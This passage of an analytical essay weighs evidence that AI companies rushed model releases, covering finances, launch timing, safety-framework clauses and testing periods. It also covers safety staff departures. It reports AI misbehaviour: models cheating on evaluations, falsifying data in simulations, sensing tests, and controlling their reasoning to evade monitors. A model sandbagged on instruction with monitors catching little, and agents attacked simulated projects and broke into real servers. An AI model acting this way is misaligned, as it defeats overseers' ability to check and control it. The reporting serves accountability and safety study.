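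The evidence for OpenAI's third-quarter results is firmer, because the Wall Street Journal saw documents that the company had given its investors. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. Anthropic's operating loss for the same quarter was $567 million, on revenue of about $17 billion. This comparison understates the gap, because OpenAI's loss is an "adjusted" figure, which usually leaves out some costs. Mowshowitz cites an adjusted profit margin of 11 percent for Anthropic and minus 109 percent for OpenAI.

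OpenAI therefore depends more on investors' goodwill. It set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and by November had raised about $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. OpenAI declined to comment. The new money roughly equals one quarter's loss, though the round may still grow to $20 billion and the company had raised $122 billion in March. Its spending plans are at least as large as Anthropic's. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, though CNBC reported three months later that OpenAI was giving investors a target of around $600 billion by 2030.

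OpenAI has not rushed to sell shares to the public, however. Altman said in September 2026 that this would be "an ill-advised moment" to do so, and cited safety. Greg Brockman, the company's president, later said he thought the company would be ready in 2027. OpenAI's large losses may also have given it financial reasons to wait, but Altman's remark is still some evidence that the company doesn't always choose the quickest way to raise money.

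Google, Meta and xAI can rely on a richer parent or owner. Google funds its models largely from advertising and cloud computing, Meta has advertising income from Facebook and Instagram, and xAI is part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in a share sale in June. None of the three has to sell its next model to stay in business, and a late Gemini model would probably make little difference to Google's accounts. But these companies are also looking for outside money. Meta wanted to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares, and SpaceX signed a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers. SpaceX and Google may also profit when their competitor Anthropic does well, since SpaceX rents it computing capacity and Google is one of its largest investors. A wealthy parent can more easily afford a delay, but its executives may still badly want to be first.

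### What executives stand to gain

Anthropic's seven founders each held roughly 240 million shares before the sale and sold 3,378,378 of them, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At $83 a share, each founder received about $280 million and kept a stake worth about $20 billion. If the share price moves by one dollar, each founder gains or loses nearly $240 million on paper.

All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, but Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* notes that the filing describes the pledges as not legally binding. Founders who keep the pledge would still have about $4 billion each. They might also want the shares to rise so they can give more away.

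According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders own has 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. Outside investors therefore can't easily remove the founders for holding back a model or stop them from rushing one out.

OpenAI has published no comparable table of its executives' holdings. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk hold very large stakes in Meta and SpaceX. At Northeast Utilities, the top two executives' pay depended partly on containing costs. No AI executive's pay is publicly known to depend on a launch date in that way. The founders' wealth gives them a reason to want their company to succeed, which could make them hasty or careful, depending on whether they think delay or an accident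 would hurt the share price more.

### What a month's delay puts at stake

OpenAI's monthly revenue would be about $5.8 billion if it really earned $70 billion a year, or about $4.2 billion if it earned $50 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $5.6 billion a month. A company would lose at most this much during a month's delay, because customers would keep paying for its existing models.

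OpenAI's growth gives a better idea of the likely loss. In Perez's *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027* (2026), Brockman says that annualized revenue grew 70 percent in the third quarter. If it ended the quarter at $50 billion, it started at about $29 billion, so monthly revenue rose by about $1.7 billion over the three months, or a little under $600 million each month. If a delay had stopped all growth for one month, OpenAI would have earned about $600 million less in that month, roughly a seventh of the upper bound. Even that is probably too much, because a single model can't have produced all the growth, which Brockman credited to a longer period of investment and to the doubling of sales to businesses.

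The loss could continue after the month if customers move to a rival and stay there. Brockman admitted that OpenAI "wasn't even in the conversation" about AI systems that write software on their own, a market where Anthropic had gained ground. Anthropic had the same problem later in the year, and Mowshowitz thought its growth had slowed in the third quarter partly because its models had become weaker relative to the competition. OpenAI cut the prices of its latest models to win more business. Large customers matter a great deal here, since Anthropic's five largest brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $180 million a month each.

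Investors' opinion of the company may matter more than any of this. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a one percent change is worth $12.5 billion, or about three months of OpenAI's revenue. A disappointing launch, or a brilliant one by a rival, could easily lower the valuation by that much while the company is trying to raise money. But nobody can calculate the loss in advance, and a serious accident could have the same effect.

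Anthropic could clearly afford to delay a release by a month. Its cash would cover the full monthly charge from SpaceXAI for several years, although it has other bills. If its executives rushed a release, they couldn't plausibly say that the company would otherwise have collapsed. OpenAI could less easily afford a delay, because it loses about $3.6 billion a month and investors offered it less than it wanted. With this much money at stake, executives at both companies have a reason to hurry, and it is stronger at OpenAI, but this doesn't show that anyone at either company did.

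### Do launches cluster?

Release dates might show whether companies time their launches to respond to each other. The research organization Epoch AI tracks which model is the most capable at any time. The lead changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and a model typically kept it for about seven weeks.

The turnover is fast, but the changes aren't clustered. Seventeen changes in that period is one about every seven and a half weeks. If they had come at random, half the gaps would have been under about five weeks. The actual median gap was seven weeks, which suggests that the changes came slightly more evenly than chance would produce, although 17 is too few to be confident. A developer who waits two months may find that someone else has taken the lead, but we can infer little from this record about whether one launch brings a rival's forward.

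The timing of some releases is consistent with the suspicion that companies respond to each other. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, 5 February 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers two days later.

Such coincidences are more common than they seem. Suppose a rival launches eight models a year on random days. The five days centered on a developer's launch make up 1.4 percent of the year, so each of the rival's launches has a 98.6 percent chance of falling outside them. The chance that all eight do is 0.986 to the eighth power, or about 90 percent, which leaves about a 10 percent chance that the rival launches something within two days of the developer. With three such rivals, the chance that at least one does so is 28 percent.

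If four companies each launched eight models a year, chance would produce about five of these close pairs a year, and about one pair would fall on the same day. Real launches probably coincide more often, because companies avoid weekends and holidays and often choose dates around the same conferences. The two pairs from 2026 are therefore weak evidence, especially as people noticed them because they were close together. A researcher would have to decide in advance what counts as a launch, list every launch by every company, and check whether close pairs were much more common than expected by chance.

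Even a convincing cluster of release dates would not show whether developers had rushed their models out or held them back. A developer may rush a model out because a rival is about to launch, which could shorten its testing. It may also hold a finished model until the rival launches, which gives it extra time to test.

TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to release their February models at 10 a.m. Pacific time and that Anthropic then moved its launch forward by 15 minutes. The change looks like rivalry, but gaining 15 minutes would not be a reason to skip a safety test.

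### Reports that a rival influenced a date

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. In September, The Wall Street Journal cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that executives had wanted to launch before the conference and draw attention away from Google. The dates fit this account, but they were public, so the match doesn't show that the sources had inside knowledge. OpenAI has said that it did not cut corners on safety, but that doesn't explain why it chose that day.

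The second case is better documented. In early December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 to excellent reviews, Altman sent employees a memo declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. The press reported the memo, and OpenAI's executives then discussed it openly. Altman postponed other projects, including advertising, so the competing interest was OpenAI's position against Google more than immediate income.

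OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Verge had reported, again from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had planned the release for later in the month and brought it forward because of competition. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had refused some employees' request for more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came that week, and that the model had been in development for months.

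Simo had an obvious reason to deny that OpenAI had rushed, but she spoke under her own name, and the people who contradict her are anonymous. Both parts of the story could be true, since people can work on something for months and still finish in a hurry. OpenAI's own statements establish that a rival's success changed its priorities, but not that it moved the release date. More time "to improve the model" could also mean better answers rather than better safeguards. The evidence about GPT-4o doesn't establish that competition moved its release date either. Under the standards used for Millstone and Davis-Besse, the claim that a competing interest moved a particular date remains "not shown" for both releases.

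OpenAI withdrew the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026 because the model did not meet its safety standards, according to Business Today. This contradicts the idea that competition always decides when a model is released, though it doesn't show what happened in 2024 or 2025.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The clearest evidence that rivals can influence safety decisions is in the companies' own safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

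OpenAI attached conditions. It must first confirm that the other company has done this, and judge that lower requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unprotected model would already have made the world more dangerous, so strict safeguards on its own model would achieve less. OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, although Axios had reported in August that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules.

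Anthropic adopted a similar clause before OpenAI did. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, with an exception only for an extreme emergency. In October 2024, Anthropic added that it might lower its requirements if another developer was about to reach the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the 2023 pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

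Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would no longer be able to do useful safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, a founder and its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Google DeepMind made a milder version of this argument in its February 2025 framework, which said that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

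These reasons are about risk to the world, and the executives may sincerely believe them. One company's pause does little good if an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. But the argument is also very convenient for a company that wants to keep selling, and the company decides whether its rivals are careless enough or close enough for the exception to apply. Protection can therefore weaken just when competition is strongest. OpenAI's version is easier to check than Anthropic's because OpenAI promises to announce any reduction and to stay more protective than the competitor.

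The published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the companies' own admissions, so they are strong evidence that all three had decided a rival's conduct could be a reason to change their safeguards. But to establish a competing interest in a particular release, an accuser would have to show that executives used such a clause, or acted on the same reasoning without mentioning it.

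Amodei made a stronger promise on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. He made no exception for rivals' actions, whereas the February 2026 policy does. If Anthropic releases a model before it has that confidence, and does so because a competitor is close behind, it could break Amodei's promise without violating its policy.

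## How long models are tested before release

Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary", and how long that is depends on what the testers have to do. They check for dangerous capabilities and attack the model's safeguards to see whether they hold (red-teaming). They also look for misaligned behaviour, in which the model does something its users and developers didn't want, such as giving a false report of its work or getting around a restriction.

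The developer's own staff usually run most of the tests, but companies also give some outsiders early access. The British government's AI Security Institute, or AISI, tests hacking ability on simulated networks, where a model might have to find a protected piece of data. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Wikipedia's *METR*. Apollo Research tests for deception and sabotage, SecureBio for dangerous knowledge of biology, and Irregular for hacking ability. The developer decides what these outsiders can test and for how long.

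### Why testing takes time

Someone first has to build the tests, and tests become too easy as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, lists two hacking tests that the company dropped because its models had become too good at them. To test whether Astra could help experts design new biological threats, OpenAI obtained unpublished laboratory results, because a model may have memorized published ones, and asked 14 outside experts what score should cause concern.

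Testers then have to find out what the model can do, which they call elicitation. A model that refuses dangerous requests can look less capable than it is. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon. Astra answered 63 percent correctly, well below OpenAI's warning level of 80 percent, which is based on experts' answers. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent. The true figure is probably in between. A tester who stopped at the first score would have concluded that the experts were still clearly ahead.

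Some tests take a long time to run. OpenAI had Astra try to break into a widely used web browser without expert help, and it succeeded after 29 hours. Experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the real product's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. If the experts had noticed the problem on the last day of a short testing period, they would have missed the more important result.

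People also have to read the results, because a score can be wrong. In one protein-design test, OpenAI found that some versions of the model had used a label in the test's software to work out how many correct answers to expect. When testers find a way around a safeguard, the developer has to repair the safeguard and test again. The repair may fail against a slightly different attack, or make the model refuse harmless requests.

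### The complaints of 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported (in an article republished by the Sun Journal) that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week. Three unnamed people said members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before the testing began, the company had invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The previous summer, OpenAI had promised the White House it would test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

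Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A representative of the team responsible for the tests, speaking anonymously, confirmed that they took a single week. He thought this had been long enough but called the timing "squeezed", and said the team had agreed afterwards not to do it again. Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

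The single week covers only the tests under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* also describes more than 100 outside red teamers, who tested successive versions of the model from early March to late June, about ten weeks before the launch on 13 May and six weeks after it. Some of the later work may have concerned features that OpenAI had held back at launch. Held said the company held them back to continue its safety work.

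In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), and also reported that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called the change reckless.

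OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised Preparedness Framework. The framework is a policy, so citing it did little to answer a question about what the company had done.

The comparison with GPT-4 may also be unfair. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it wrote that it had spent six months aligning the model, or training it to behave as intended. If the six months in the comparison refers to this period, it includes time spent improving the model as well as testing it. The few days that one tester had in 2025 could then be only a small part of the equivalent period.

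Other complaints were about system cards published after release. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) appeared on 8 August, 87 days after the model's launch, and until then users couldn't read how OpenAI had tested it. Google and xAI drew similar criticism in the press in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 came out before their system cards. Google replied that its release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. A late card doesn't prove that the tests were late too, but outsiders can't tell whether they were until they see the card.

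### What outside testers had to work with

METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025, much longer than the "days" in the Financial Times report. But METR did not examine the model's alignment or its usefulness for making weapons.

Testers with good access to a model may still not get a clear result. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra. OpenAI gave METR the final version, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning (the text it writes while working through a problem). METR tried to measure how long a task the model could complete, but the model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, and the result depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.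 In Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR is quite positive about OpenAI, and takes it as a good sign that the company detected and reported such behaviour itself.

Apollo had three days to test Astra, and for two of them it had fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that, with so little time, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

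| Model | Outside tester | Time and version | What remained unchecked or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR | Access four weeks before release | Alignment, and risks from misuse |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | The final version, and one without safeguards | How long a task the model could complete |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo | Three days, on a near-final version | Whether low rates of misbehaviour meant that the model was well aligned |
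| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | A "limited amount" of time, with no figure given | How well monitors would catch misbehaviour while the model carried out tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | A pre-release version, and one trained not to refuse, with no time given | Whether the model's best plan for evading biosecurity screening would work in practice |

METR's four weeks in 2025 and Apollo's three days in 2026 don't establish a trend, because the two groups do different work. A fair comparison would follow the same tester from one model to the next. The figures also don't show whether Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI treats outside testers better. *METR*, a web page that summarizes the results, reports that METR also tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but that alone is little evidence of how long METR had. As with Northeast Utilities' files, a developer that publishes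 its testers' complaints may look worse than one that doesn't.

### Can automation replace time?

OpenAI's reply about efficiency is worth taking seriously, because computers can now run a huge number of tests quickly. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 programming tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra continue them in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misaligned behaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A person reading 200 of these tasks a day would need about nine months to read them all.

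OpenAI also used automated attackers to search for ways around Astra's safeguards. It estimates that one part of this work took the equivalent of 200,000 hours of computing on one standard AI chip, which 5,000 chips could do in less than two days. OpenAI chose what to count, and more computing doesn't always mean better tests.

Earlier preparation can also shorten the final stage. Four private red-teaming firms tested Astra's safeguards, and OpenAI says such firms have worked with it on several launches and know its systems well. GPT-4o's testers rehearsed for a few weeks so they could start as soon as they had the final model. In both cases, counting only the days between the final version and the launch would understate the work.

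But some tests can't go much faster. The browser attack took 41 hours in total, more than half the time Apollo had, even though Astra could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself. The testers could plan the second attempt only after studying the first.

Testing earlier versions can also mislead, because a model can change late in training. OpenAI's monitors read Astra's reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so they become less reliable if the model can control what it writes there. OpenAI tested this control by giving its models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. Among reasoning passages of similar length, Astra succeeded 61 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16 percent. This ability grew during Astra's training, so a test of an early version could have been falsely reassuring.

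Running many tests helps even less if the model can tell it is being tested. Apollo found that at Astra's highest reasoning setting, its reasoning mentioned being tested in about half the samples. OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes, though it caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if the model did this without being instructed to, the company probably couldn't catch it reliably. Running the same test more times would not solve that problem, so someone would have to design a better test.

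AISI designed a new test for Astra after other models had attacked real open-source software projects. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they clearly prohibited using it. When OpenAI published the system card, AISI was still running experiments to find out whether Astra did this only because it had noticed that the projects weren't real. AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release.

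OpenAI offered Astra to selected organizations first, and The Next Web (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users would get access within days. Releasing a model in stages gives a developer some chance to stop the wider release if testers find something alarming, but AISI could not have answered its question in a few days.

Automation therefore weakens the argument that a shorter testing period must mean less testing. But it doesn't show that three days is enough to understand a model that behaves in unfamiliar ways, and Apollo and AISI both said limited time had weakened their results.

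### Less time, worse tests or an ignored warning?

Critics of OpenAI often combine three accusations: that it spent less time on testing, that its tests became worse, and that its executives cut testing despite a warning of serious danger. Each accusation needs its own evidence, and only the last would meet the first two conditions for executive failure.

There is fairly good evidence that testing became shorter in the period up to 2025. OpenAI's representative confirmed the single week of testing for GPT-4o, and the company defended faster tests in its response to the Financial Times. It is less certain how much time OpenAI saved, since the figures come from unnamed people and may not measure the same thing. The evidence after that period is too incomplete to show whether testing periods are still getting shorter.

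The claim that the tests became worse depends more on the newspaper's anonymous sources. According to City AM's summary, some researchers complained that OpenAI no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons. That complaint wouldn't accurately describe 2026, when OpenAI tested a version of Astra trained not to refuse and SecureBio ran its own checks. But most of what the public knows about those tests comes from OpenAI's system card, and better tests in 2026 wouldn't prove that the 2025 tests were good.

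Neither accusation shows what executives knew. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so closely held that "I could never really tell what we had promised". Executives could use that secrecy to hide a broken promise, but it could also leave them badly informed themselves, which would be an ordinary organizational failure.

### GPT-4o and the four conditions

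The Washington Post's account of GPT-4o has enough detail to compare with each of the four conditions.

The newspaper's sources said that employees had complained about the compressed schedule. OpenAI's representative said he had spoken to company leaders in April, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, because he realized that time would be tight. If so, top executives heard a concern about the schedule. Nobody in the article claims to have told an executive that GPT-4o was dangerous, and the employees expected it to pass its tests. These accounts are all anonymous, and they don't show that anyone warned executives of serious harm. Even if one treats the representative's account as an admission by the company, the company admitted only that time was short.

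The same account makes a knowing choice harder to prove. The representative said he and the leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team also had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. These preparations look like an effort to make a short schedule work. The agreement also makes the party less damning, since OpenAI expected to launch some version of GPT-4o in May whatever the tests found.

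The fallback plan might still have failed, though. The team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises the company's leaders, that the group would have limited time to analyse the results. It might therefore have missed a worrying one, and nobody can know whether the leaders would have switched versions. Because the evidence on both sides is anonymous, it also does not establish that anyone knowingly chose to accept serious danger.

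A competing interest is not shown either, since only unnamed sources say that OpenAI chose the date to get ahead of Google.

The tests were for catastrophic risks, and OpenAI had a rule against deploying any model that it rated above "medium" on them. No such catastrophe is known to have followed. But in 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him and that the company had rushed its safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility.

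The shortened testing has not been shown to have caused harm, because a claim in a lawsuit is not proof and the week of tests was meant to find different dangers from those alleged. But a suit over GPT-4o could reveal OpenAI's messages from April and May 2024, as the utilities' suit revealed Northeast's records. The messages might show whether anyone told Altman or Murati anything beyond the fact that the schedule was tight.

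## Why safety staff left and what they said

A lawsuit can take years to make executives' messages public. Until then, former employees are often the only people willing to say what those executives heard. Since 2024, many safety staff at AI companies have resigned or lost their jobs, and a good number have criticized their former employers. A resignation alone shows only that someone wanted to leave. It supports the first condition for executive failure, that a warning reached the top, if the person identifies a decision, the harm it could cause, and who heard the warning.

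In the main cases, some safety staff left because they objected to a particular decision. Others had lost confidence in their company, or in the whole industry, without pointing to one decision. The rest left for other reasons or gave no reason.

### Objections to particular decisions

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. According to Fortune (2024), Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. Sutskever, who had reportedly helped remove Altman as chief executive the previous November, made no such criticism in public.

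Leike's statement is mostly about priorities in general, but he made one concrete complaint, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (the computing power its research needed), according to Wccftech. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 percent of its computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites unnamed sources who said the team never received that share. Quartz's summary of Kahn's report adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

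But one source said OpenAI had never made clear whether it had promised 20 percent or 5 percent a year for four years. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at 1 to 2 percent, which would fall short of either figure.

If OpenAI's leaders did refuse the chips, they made a choice against the wishes of their own safety researchers. But the choice affected research on future systems, and these accounts include no report that Leike's team had warned the leaders that a particular model was about to hurt people.

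OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the team, and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner gives a different account, which Mowshowitz relates in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo about protecting OpenAI's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and research secrets from theft, especially by the Chinese government. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so. He says OpenAI later told him the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than giving him another warning. The main reason the company stated was a document he had shared with outside researchers.

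Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni feared that people would lose the ability to read a model's reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors rely on to catch misbehaviour. That summer, employees at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model think for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He had also posted a link to a similar proposal in an internal channel that included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

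In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. Korbak says he complained internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI told the newspaper that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure outsiders could not see its intellectual property, and METR ended up with a limited inquiry. OpenAI has therefore acknowledged that it had a competing interest in a specific safety decision, which companies rarely do. Still, nearly every company protects its trade secrets, and METR did publish a detailed report.

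OpenAI and three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they followed the company's norms at the time and that senior people supported Balesni's work with other developers. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. It also says the breach went beyond what their letter described, but does not say what else it involved.

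Outsiders can't tell who is right about the firings, but this has little bearing on whether Balesni's warning reached top executives. OpenAI doesn't deny the danger he described. Its research leaders said they agreed the whole industry must preserve the ability to monitor models, and Pachocki has publicly called that ability "fragile". It would be harder to show that executives still approved a model whose reasoning was less readable. The Information reported on 1 September that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking, but Pachocki called the report "confused".

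### Loss of confidence

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company was "fairly close" to developing AGI but not ready for what would follow. AGI (artificial general intelligence), which is OpenAI's goal, is a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. He also complained that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. He has also alleged that GPT-4 reached users in India too early, in violation of OpenAI's own safety procedures. It isn't clear whether top executives had heard a warning beforehand.

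William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024. That September, he told a Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith in the company to make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. According to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*, he also said that for long periods, employees could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models. This somewhat supports Aschenbrenner's concern about security, but security weaknesses can result from ordinary neglect as easily as from executive decisions.

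Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, left in October 2024 on friendlier terms. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. He objected to growing limits on what he could publish but thanked Altman for comments on a draft of his farewell post, as Fortune (2024) noted. Brundage didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find his view of readiness controversial, which may be evidence that they knew the company was unready. He added, however, that whether it was on track to be ready in time was a separate question. OpenAI told reporters in September 2026 that its latest model was AGI, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr (2026). Brundage's post can't show whether the company was ready by then.

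David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, which gave him a better view of its launches than most. He resigned around the beginning of October 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), Robinson blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they come up, and wrote that his colleagues "try to make good choices". His account is damaging, but it suggests overconfidence more than a knowing choice.

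Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention than any of these. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon had spent three years at the two companies, the last four months at Anthropic, and worked on the first stage of training rather than on safety. In Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he says he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared it would have to as the race intensified. His account is therefore evidence against executive failure at Anthropic, at least during his four months there.

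Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger's reply carries more weight than the resignation because he is senior, still works there and gave his name. It suggests Anthropic's leaders can't claim that nobody warned them of the danger. His freedom to post it also counts in the company's favour. Reporter.gr, relaying the Wall Street Journal, describes Coxon as one of the first Anthropic employees to leave over safety. Another, a safety researcher, left earlier in 2026 to pursue poetry, warning that the world was in danger.

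Coxon repeated his warning to the New York City Council on 5 October, and Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, joined by video. Turner said the industry might be building "our own adversary". The former employees described a reckless culture, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), but in the press accounts they discussed where the race is heading, not how any executive responded to a particular warning. When lawmakers asked about the firings at OpenAI, company representative Morgan Dwyer said she had not been involved and didn't know the reason, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*.

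### Quieter exits and dissolved teams

Several senior people left OpenAI's safety work without a public dispute. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, joined Anthropic in August 2024. Lilian Weng, the safety lead, left in November and later joined Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati founded. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports both moves. Johannes Heidecke, a later head of safety, had also left by October 2026. These departures don't count as warnings unless the people who left say more.

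OpenAI also broke up three safety teams in about a year. It disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024. That October it disbanded Brundage's AGI readiness team and moved its members elsewhere. By April 2025 it had divided the work of the Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, among several groups. The company had moved one head of that team, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, became an intern on a healthcare project because, he said, he wanted to build things again.

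Dissolving a team can weaken safety work, because nobody is left whose main job is to argue for it, but it can also be an ordinary reorganization. OpenAI said it had consolidated its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, and its tests of Astra show that it still looked for catastrophic risks in 2026. An accuser could use the dissolved teams in a case against executives only by showing that some work stopped and that someone had warned against stopping it.

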